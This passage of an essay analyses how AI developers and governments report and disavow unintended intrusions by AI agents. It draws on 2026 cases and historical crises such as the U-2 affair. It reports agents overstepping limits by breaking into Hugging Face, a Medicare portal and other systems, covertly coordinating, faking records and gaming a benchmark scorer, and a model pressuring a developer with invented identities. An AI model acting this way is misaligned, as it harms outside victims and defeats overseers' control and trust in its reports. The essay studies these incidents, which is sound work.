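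A voluntary code of practice makes the EU deadline more specific. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. They then send updates and a final report. Reporting in stages is sensible when facts are incomplete, because the first report doesn't have to explain everything.

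These duties don't apply to the market-research company, which only uses somebody else's model. The model's developer would probably have nothing to report in California or New York either. The login injured nobody, and SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In Europe, a developer that had signed the code might have to report the login if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

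Even if a law applied, meeting its deadline might not help the company's credibility. The ministry traced the login within a day, so a report that reaches a Californian office two weeks later does nothing to show good faith. The ministry might never see the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public-records law. The deadlines in California and New York start only when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly gets more time.

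Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill the gap, because they usually require the organisation that held the data, here the ministry, to notify people. According to The Vanguard USA, a bill in the US Senate would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents to the government within 72 hours.

Legislators designed these duties to help their own governments spot dangerous models, and they may do that well. To help victims, a law would need a lower threshold and a separate duty to send a short notice directly to anyone whose system an agent entered without permission, wherever the victim is. The first notice shouldn't have to explain the cause, because a company that had to decide who was to blame first would send the warning too late.

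### What channels do governments have?

The company can write to the ministry's security staff itself, but its letter is little evidence of whether its home government was involved, so the ministry also needs to hear from that government. If the army's agent closes the port, a government has to send the message from the start, and both sides need to know in advance who will send and receive it.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled these questions for nuclear accidents in an agreement signed on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render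 it harmless or destroy it.

The agreement also required each side to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or were interfered with, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side had to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each had to act in a way that reduced the chance of being misunderstood, and either could ask the other for information. Urgent messages would go mainly through the hotline, the direct link between the two capitals created in 1963.

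Several of these features would suit AI agents. The duty covers unexplained incidents, so a government doesn't have to finish its investigation before it sends a warning. A government has to act as well as warn, and the other side can sometimes see whether it does. The right to ask questions helps a government that detects something strange but doesn't want to accuse anyone. The port's government could use it on the first morning to ask whether the army had any agents on the port's network.

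The hotline was a text link, which gave both governments time to translate and think. Its operators sent test messages every hour, so neither side had to wonder in a crisis whether the equipment worked. A channel for AI incidents would need the same routine testing. It would also need someone on duty with the authority to get an agent switched off, because a diplomat who needs two days to find the right military unit can't offer much reassurance.

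Nuclear accidents are an easier subject for an agreement, though, because they are extremely rare and governments control the weapons. AI incidents are much more common and often involve private companies that the government knows little about. If states reported every blocked login, important warnings could get lost among thousands of trivial ones. A workable agreement would need a threshold for urgent warnings, such as interference with military networks, hospitals, power supplies or elections, and a slower channel for other incidents.

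The United States and Russia extended their nuclear channels to cyber incidents in 2013. They agreed to use the centres that already exchanged arms-control notices, and added a direct line between senior security officials. States without such arrangements can use the directory of cyber-incident contacts that the United Nations opened in 2024, or national computer emergency teams. These routes are probably good enough for the trade ministry, but a government that fears an attack will want to speak to someone more senior.

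### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, together with a regular dialogue. Axios reported the American name for the dialogue as "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement quoted by The Express Tribune called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

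A shared definition of an incident matters more than a shared name. Under the American practices, an agent misled by an attacker has not caused a control incident, but China would surely want a warning if such an agent were inside one of its power stations. The two governments would also have to decide whether the channel covers private companies' agents, how quickly the other side must answer and whether a warning counts as an admission of responsibility. If it does, officials will consult lawyers before sending one. The agreement could say that a warning does not settle who is liable, so that governments can argue about compensation later.

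An agent that enters a foreign military network by mistake may look like one that a government sent to prepare an attack. Without a trusted channel, the government that owns the agent may stay silent for fear of blame, and the other government will probably treat the silence as evidence of guilt. Chinese and Western researchers have argued that each side needs a way to show that an intrusion was not deliberate. For example, *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based partly on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

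The other government probably wouldn't believe a warning alone, because both governments spy on each other's networks and each would like the other to treat a discovered operation as an accident. This problem was smaller for nuclear weapons. A country that wanted to start a nuclear war would hardly begin with a single missile, so a lone launch would support the claim that it was an accident. A careful spy, however, would work through single quiet logins, so finding one doesn't support the claim of an accident.

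A dishonest government could use the channel to gain time. It might report that an agent has escaped into a rival's network and ask the rival to wait six hours while engineers recall it, which would give the agent six more hours to copy files. The rival should therefore feel free to block the agent at once, and the warning should include the details needed to do so, such as the agent's network addresses and the accounts it is using. Those details are much more persuasive than an apology, because a government that wanted the operation to continue would have reason to withhold them.

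Such details are also sensitive because they might reveal how a military agent works or which weakness it used to get in, and the recipient could use that knowledge elsewhere. Governments will probably share details about a commercial agent more readily than details about a military one, although a military agent is more likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests and exchanges about minor incidents would make a refusal less likely and give each side a record of warnings to compare with its own logs. An eleventh warning would deserve more trust if the first ten had proved accurate, though a patient spy could build up such a record before abusing it.

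## How have AI companies' disavowals been received?

In 2026 several AI developers had to admit that their agents had broken into outsiders' systems. The developers said they had not intended this, and the victims and governments that responded publicly mostly believed them. The complaints were about slow warnings and weak control over the agents.

The table compares the main incidents. The last five rows are based on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and a dash marks a point that the timeline leaves open.

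| Incident | Who brought it to light | When the victim heard | What the company admitted | Evidence it opened | What it gave up | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | After 9 days | Its models did it, and it had missed warnings | A technical report, and about 1,300 transcripts for outside investigators | The main model involved, and two weeks of some training | The victim saw no malice but asked for full records and computing power |
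| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (OpenAI) | OpenAI | After 83 days | Its model did it, and the warning came too late | A technical briefing for officials | Money and computing power for a wider review | The government accepted that it was unintended, but opened an inquiry |
| Three organisations, before 30 July (Anthropic) | Anthropic | — | Its models broke in during tests | A public post | — | — |
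| Three companies, May (Google) | The Wall Street Journal | — | Its model broke in during a test | — | — | — |
| One company, before 5 August (Meta) | Meta | — | Its model broke in after a mistake in a partner's test | — | — | The partner called it a known fault |
| Philadelphia police website, 18 July (Anthropic) | Anthropic | — | Its model sent a false tip about a murder | A public report | — | The tip was marked as spam |
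| Canadian archives website, 28 May and 9 June (owner uncertain) | Transluce, a research lab | 111 days after the second attempt | Nothing, though OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings | — | — | The government saw no sign of a successful break-in |

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told the police but did not know whose agents they were.

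According to OpenAI's technical report, the company also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the company's own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Because the two companies' records matched, neither had to rely on the other's word about whose agents had acted.

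OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking with some of their usual refusals turned off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the same day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point the two companies' accounts of how the agents got in still differed.

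Hugging Face's later analysis gave him better grounds for this belief. One of the employees who wrote it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's statement because Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, although OpenAI also contributed to the analysis.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wanted a transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Both asked how OpenAI had lost control, and neither suggested that the company had ordered the attack.

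On 28 July Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared. The article points out that his request depended on calling the incident an autonomous attack. Some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test. If they are right, OpenAI might owe Hugging Face an apology but would have less reason to fund defences for the whole industry. Delangue therefore had something to gain from accepting that the agents had acted on their own. He was also an unusual victim, since Lawfare describes his first reaction as close to giddy.

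### What could outside investigators confirm?

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published their own report the same day. Wijk and two colleagues had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

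About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than, as OpenAI had said in July, to steal the answers.

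OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both motives. It adds that the scorer never made the check the agents had anticipated, so the attack did not improve their scores. The disagreement about motive hardly affects the disavowal, because the agents were trying to pass a test in either case. OpenAI would also have had little reason to order the attack, since cheating made its test less informative.

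The agents' written reasoning also supports the disavowal. One agent noted that its instructions were to attack the test target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give the order, then posted "GO" on their shared message board, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

Written reasoning can be misleading, and these agents had experimented with faking their records. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the fakes were small tests. They saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a later summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The transcripts are therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

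They are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, so it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. Yet OpenAI's technical report contains some awkward facts about its staff. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

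This resembles the earlier example of engineers who watch an agent misbehave in tests and leave it running. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand the significance of the message board, but the outside investigators did not check this. To its credit, OpenAI published these facts itself, but they show that its August claim that "no human directed" the attack is narrower than it first appears. Perhaps nobody gave an order, but some employees had seen warning signs and let the tests continue.

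A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information and allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

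OpenAI did give them more access when they asked. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and supplied fuller transcripts after they pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had been hiding an order in those transcripts, it would have had good reason to refuse.

A few members of the public suspected OpenAI of welcoming the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social-media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The article calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with the police involved. That seems right, but the suspicion is understandable, because an AI developer that disavows a sophisticated attack also advertises how capable its model is. A company gets no such benefit from disavowing an employee's burglary.

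### Did the training pause make OpenAI more believable?

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model that was mainly responsible and restricted access to it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security work was very costly and caused major delays, and the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

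Shutting down the research model is stronger evidence for the disavowal than the training pause, because a company that had used the model to attack Hugging Face would have lost its weapon. OpenAI had another reason for the pause, which would have applied even if it had ordered the attack. It thought that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

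The pause did more to support the claim that OpenAI could regain control, because OpenAI used the time to test and strengthen its security. But the pause did not prove the claim, and in late September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of that model's unauthorised behaviour.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion did less damage than the Hugging Face break-in but caused a bigger political row. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and its statistics portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

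Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Nobody in the government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told no one in Australia for another 29 days. It had known about the Medicare intrusion for at least two weeks when it published its Hugging Face report on 26 August.

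OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email described the weakness OpenAI's model had found and what the model had read, and offered a briefing with evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

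Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI stated that "our models took actions we did not intend".

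The government did not dispute that the agent had broken in without being asked. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said of the intrusion that "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here". He saw the lack of instruction as a reason to worry about the technology. Albanese assumed that there were commercial reasons for researching medicine spending, whereas OpenAI said that the agent was taking part in an evaluation, but he did not suggest that anyone had ordered the break-in.

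The government had good reason to keep the dispute in proportion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government closed the portal, moved the data to a safer system, set up a task force and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency. It also said it would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, although computer-crime laws usually require human intent.

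On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologising and said the company had work to do to rebuild trust with Australians. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

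Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and that it would now notify them immediately and send regular updates. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

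This admission makes the disavowal more credible, since a company that had wanted the data could have kept quiet. But Australia criticised OpenAI harshly for confessing late, and would probably have had nothing to criticise if OpenAI had never confessed. Another developer that finds an old intrusion in its records might conclude that silence is safer, unless governments punish concealment more severely than the intrusion.

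In late July, OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases" of account misuse beyond Hugging Face. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for others. This spending is some evidence of good faith, because every new incident embarrasses the company and may cost it money. But OpenAI runs the search itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it has left out.

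The government was considering a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November, at a senator's request, show that its staff had worried about OpenAI announcing the intrusion before they were ready.

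### What did other developers say?

Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and announced them on 30 July. The models had been playing a hacking game in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret, but they broke into real organisations instead. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not wanted these organisations hacked, but it had told the models to hack something. The same is true of OpenAI and its agents at Hugging Face. The Medicare agent had no such instructions, so OpenAI could disavow the break-in itself as well as the choice of target. That case still drew the angriest response, which suggests that the instructions mattered less to the government than the delay.

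Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The model guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's explanation that this happened during a security test is plausible, but its admission is weaker evidence of good faith than a voluntary one would have been.

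Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration in a test conducted by the security firm Irregular. Irregular, which also ran Google's tests, said the cause was an issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If the same fault affected both developers' tests, the two disclosures together provide little more evidence of the developers' intentions than one would. Meta's explanation covers how its model reached the internet, but not why the model attacked a real company once there. Meta had also chosen both the model and the testing partner.

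A false police tip from an Anthropic model shows how a vague task can weaken a disavowal. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic surely did not want this, but filling in a form on a web page is the kind of task it had asked for.

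In another case, Anthropic had trouble showing that it could stop its agent. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, its model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into accepting malware. In October, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic said that it had struggled to make the model give up the attack, and that telling it real people were involved had not been enough. It added that its newer models were less likely to act this way. A victim who believed this account might still want the company's agents kept away.

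OpenAI did not disavow the attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce thought they resembled other activity it had linked to OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and was in contact with Canadian officials. This was the right answer if OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done, because either a denial or a disavowal could have turned out to be false. But it left Canada with no one to hold responsible nearly four months after the second attempt.

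### Why did so few people doubt the disavowals?

The simplest explanation is that the developers had little to gain from these break-ins. OpenAI did not need Australian health statistics that Marles called "not particularly sensitive" and that the government later published. Suppose Australia began with a 1% suspicion that someone had ordered the intrusion, instead of the 30% in the trade ministry example. With the same invented rates, disavowing the act and refusing to open company records would raise that suspicion only to about 4%, compared with 66% for the ministry. Australia could therefore accept OpenAI's word without inspecting much evidence, so its acceptance does not show that the evidence was good.

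The victims were also mostly friendly. Hugging Face and OpenAI already did business with each other, and after the attack OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. Australia is a close ally of the United States and wants American AI companies to invest there. None of the incidents caused serious physical harm, and none exposed secrets that a rival government would obviously want.

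The sample is small, and most of these incidents are public because a developer chose to disclose them. A developer that had ordered a break-in would be unlikely to do that. Some victims are anonymous and may have complained in private. The cases therefore show how the public and friendly governments responded to disavowals that were probably true. They provide very little evidence about whether anyone could have recognised a false one.

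No comparable incident between rival governments had become public by the autumn of 2026. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an opinion column, mentions a Chinese model that exploited a loophole in its test environment, and argues that Chinese agents will probably do something more worrying eventually. If such an agent entered an American government server, Washington would have much more reason than Canberra had to suspect that the intrusion was ordered. An email that reached a public inbox 83 days later would look more like an attempt to hide an operation until it had finished than like carelessness.

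## When have governments' disavowals stopped escalation, and when have they failed?

Governments have had to explain to their rivals what their officers, pilots and missiles did, and four crises are especially useful for comparison with AI agents: the Japanese army's seizure of Mukden in 1931, the sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in 1937, the loss of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960, and the missile that India fired into Pakistan in 2022. A disavowal could at most persuade the other side to hold back, because in each case the agent belonged to an organ of the state and the government would have remained legally responsible under the modern rules on state responsibility.

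### Mukden: Tokyo could not stop its army

Japan owned a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and stationed the Kwantung Army there to guard it. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of that army set off an explosion on the line near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered this. According to telegrams summarised in the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, Japanese troops had occupied Mukden and three other towns by the next day. The telegrams also include a Japanese consular claim that 400 Chinese troops had cut the railway.

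American officials disagreed about who was behind the attack. The US minister in China, Nelson Johnson, telegraphed on 22 September that Japan had apparently planned it long in advance. *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*, an official American history, records that he saw no evidence that it was an accident or the work of irresponsible minor officials. In Washington, the Japanese ambassador told Secretary of State Henry Stimson that the attack did not represent his government, which reassured Stimson.

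Both men were partly right. The attack was carefully planned, but mainly by a colonel and a lieutenant colonel, not ministers. Evidence of planning shows that somebody wanted an act, but not that the principal did. Observers could also easily mistake an AI agent's planning for its principal's intent, because a break-in that takes forty well-chosen steps looks like an operation somebody ordered, even if the agent chose every step itself.

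Tokyo then promised to withdraw. On 24 September, news agencies reported that some troops had started to leave, and on 30 September Japan and China accepted a League of Nations resolution under which Japanese troops would return to the railway zone as soon as possible. But a Chinese official had already told American diplomats that the occupation was spreading and trains were still being bombed, according to papers transcribed in *90 years ago today (2021)*.

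On 8 October Japanese aircraft bombed Chinchow, a city well outside the zone. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* describes Stimson's next meeting with the Japanese ambassador. Stimson said the ambassador's explanation and the League resolution had reassured him at first, but the bombing and the General Staff's refusal to withdraw now suggested that Japan would break its commitments. Japan's foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, had made matters worse by calling the bombing unimportant, and the ambassador did not try to defend this remark. The ambassador begged Stimson to do nothing for the time being, but Stimson refused to promise that.

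Stimson had stopped trusting Tokyo's assurances about the future because its army was visibly doing the opposite, but nothing in the memorandum suggests that he now thought Tokyo had ordered the original attack. The cabinet also weakened its own disavowal by acting in ways that, for a company, would have ratified its agent's act. Within days of the attack, it agreed to pay for troops whom the Japanese commander in Korea had sent across the border without permission, and a year later Japan recognised the puppet state that the army had set up.

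Japan's disavowal gained it about three weeks of American patience, during which the army consolidated its position in Manchuria. The United States probably would not have fought over Manchuria in the middle of the Depression, whatever the Japanese government said. China was losing the territory, so it hardly mattered to the Chinese who had given the order.

### The *Panay*: Washington doubted the excuse and accepted it

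In December 1937, during the war between Japan and China, the *Panay* was evacuating American diplomats and other citizens from Nanking. The ship displayed prominent American flags, and Americans had told the Japanese authorities where it was, according to EBSCO's *Panay incident*. On 12 December Japanese naval aircraft sank it on the Yangtze, along with three ships belonging to an American oil company. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Panay Incident* reports three dead and 48 wounded.

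Japan's first note reached the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, two days later, as Grew (1937) reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. Japan accepted responsibility but called the attack a mistake, blaming poor communications and bad visibility. It also recalled the commander of the aircraft.

The excuse was doubtful because an American naval court of inquiry found that several flags had been clearly visible, according to Prologue Magazine, a publication of the US National Archives. On 20 December Japan admitted that its army had machine-gunned the ship and the survivors after the bombing. The admission was embarrassing, but it is only modest evidence of good faith because survivors were already describing what they had seen.

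The formal apology arrived on Christmas Eve. Grew reported that the Japanese foreign minister would publish only a summary in Japan, but did not mind if the Americans printed the full text. This let Japan apologise properly to the Americans while drawing less attention to it at home.

In April 1938 Japan paid the American claim of $2,214,007.36 in full, including $455,727.87 for the gunboat. Time wrote that it paid "as quietly as possible". The payment officially closed the matter and gave Washington something to present to the American public, though it does not show that the attack was an accident.

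A government can therefore accept a disavowal without believing it. The US government had its own evidence against the story about visibility but let the matter rest. Many Americans wanted to stay out of Asia's wars. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted by only 209 to 188 against taking up a constitutional amendment that would have required a referendum before most declarations of war. Japan also sank no other American warship before Pearl Harbor, although its forces went on damaging American property in China. If they had sunk another gunboat that January, compensation would probably not have settled the matter.

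### The U-2: four accounts in nine days

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had sent to photograph military sites. The American, Soviet, British and French leaders were due to meet in Paris on 16 May. The American government changed its account three times in the days after the plane was lost. The table uses the texts collected in *United States Intelligence Flights Over the Soviet Union (1993)* and related official records.

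| Date | What the US government said | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 May | A weather plane from the space agency NASA had gone missing near the Turkish border | Denial that the US had sent a spy plane |
| 7 May | A spy flight had probably taken place, but nobody in Washington had authorised it | Disavowal |
| 9 May | The president had ordered such intelligence-gathering in general, but did not authorise specific missions | Partial disavowal |
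| 11 May | The president confirmed his orders and defended the flights as necessary | Admission |

Officials had prepared the weather cover story in advance. President Dwight Eisenhower later told his advisers that the first statement was a blunder because it assumed the plane had been destroyed. The government also failed to control who spoke for it. An official recalled in ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015) that Eisenhower had told everyone except the State Department to keep quiet. The official was still drafting a statement when a news ticker showed NASA had already released the cover story.

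The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, set a trap by announcing on 5 May that his forces had shot down a spy plane without mentioning that they had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. That evening a Soviet deputy foreign minister let slip at a reception that the Soviets were questioning him. The American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, cabled this to Washington at once, but the US government had already decided to stick to its story, according to the U.S. Department of State's documentary history. The next day a spokesman said there had never been a deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and displayed what he said was film from the plane's camera.

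A principal that invents a story therefore risks being exposed if the other side has better evidence. The trade ministry in the earlier example could set the same trap by asking the market-research company an innocent-sounding question about its agent without mentioning the server logs it already has.

The disavowal of 7 May was false too. A White House memorandum of 25 April records that, after a check with Eisenhower, the CIA could carry out one more operation before 1 May. The Soviet government did not have this memorandum, but it found a contradiction in the American statement. In its note of 10 May, it asked in effect why the statement defended such flights as necessary if Washington had not approved this one. A company would contradict itself in the same way if it wrote that nobody ordered the login and then explained why it needed the ministry's figures.

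Khrushchev also argued that the disavowal was damaging even if it was true, asking what people could think of a government in which such an operation could take place without permission. The Americans were either lying or not in control of their own spy planes. Thompson saw the problem but still recommended denying, if possible, that Eisenhower had known, as long as the government also took "drastic action" to stop such flights from happening without the president's knowledge.

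Khrushchev might have accepted a denial that Eisenhower knew about the U-2 flights. He had suggested in public that Eisenhower probably did not know, and according to Time's *The Fellow Traveler* he had been assuring his colleagues that he could handle Eisenhower. The U.S. Department of State's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* concludes that Khrushchev would have continued with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowledge and the United States had apologised. Instead, Eisenhower took responsibility. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that he condemn the flights, end them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had suspended them for the rest of his presidency but refused to apologise, and Khrushchev withdrew from the summit.

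A better lie might not have saved the summit. A president who claimed ignorance would have had to punish people for following his orders, and they might later have talked. Khrushchev may also have wanted a way out of the meeting. Thompson thought Khrushchev might already have decided that he would get nowhere on Berlin, his main concern, and according to the documentary history, Khrushchev used the incident to sabotage the meeting. The State Department's two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the evidence does not show which is right.

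The lies also did longer-term harm. Khrushchev told Thompson on 9 May that Moscow had stopped protesting about overflights because Washington had blandly denied an earlier one. On 1 July, Soviet forces shot down another American reconnaissance plane, an RB-47, over the Barents Sea. This time the United States denied that the plane had entered Soviet airspace and proposed a joint investigation, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The RB-47 Airplane Incident*. Thompson told Khrushchev that the crew had had strict orders to stay out. In the National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation*, Khrushchev replies that this does not correspond with reality. He might have rejected any explanation, because accepting this one meant admitting that his own forces were at fault, but the U-2 affair made it much easier to reject.

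### India's missile: Pakistan held back before it had an explanation

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over India, according to The Defense Post's *Pakistan Prepared to Retaliate Against Indian Missile Mishap* (2022). The object was an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes, crossed into Pakistan and damaged a house in the city of Mian Channu. Nobody was hurt.

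Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. India did not use the hotline between the two armies' senior commanders, but its air force shut down its missile systems to prevent further launches. The shutdown was the right first step, but Pakistan could not see it and nobody told Pakistan.

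Pakistan publicised the incident the next day. On 11 March, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired the missile, called this "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. If Bloomberg's sources are right, this statement cannot explain why Pakistan held its fire on the first evening, because it came two days later. The best evidence that the launch was not a deliberate attack was that India had fired only one missile, which carried no live warhead and hit nothing of military value. A single quiet login by an AI agent would be much weaker evidence that no attack was intended.

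India's admission may have helped keep things calm, but it did not satisfy Pakistan. In *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the explanation simplistic and demanded a joint investigation. India never agreed to one. In August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, which changed the official cause from a technical fault to human error. Pakistan replied a day later that India could not hide systemic faults behind individual mistakes, and complained that India had still not explained why it took so long to admit the launch.

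This complaint was fair, because dismissing three officers did not show that the next crew could not make the same mistake. *The Indian Missile Launch in Pakistan*, from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that either the commander must have removed the locks and used the launch codes, or India's missiles lack rigorous safeguards. India faced much the same choice as the United States had in 1960, between looking dishonest and looking out of control.

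More details came out because one of the dismissed officers sued. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) reports that a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war". The government also said a court martial would have been inadvisable, partly because the evidence was sensitive. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports the air force's account that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still plugged in but failed to stop the launcher's commander from carrying out an unsafe launch. The officer who sued replied that he had been trained only in maintenance and had followed his procedures.

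Outsiders thus learned more from an employment dispute than from the official inquiry. A human agent who is unfairly blamed has a reason to contradict the principal in public. An AI agent will not sue over its dismissal, so the other side loses a possible source of evidence.

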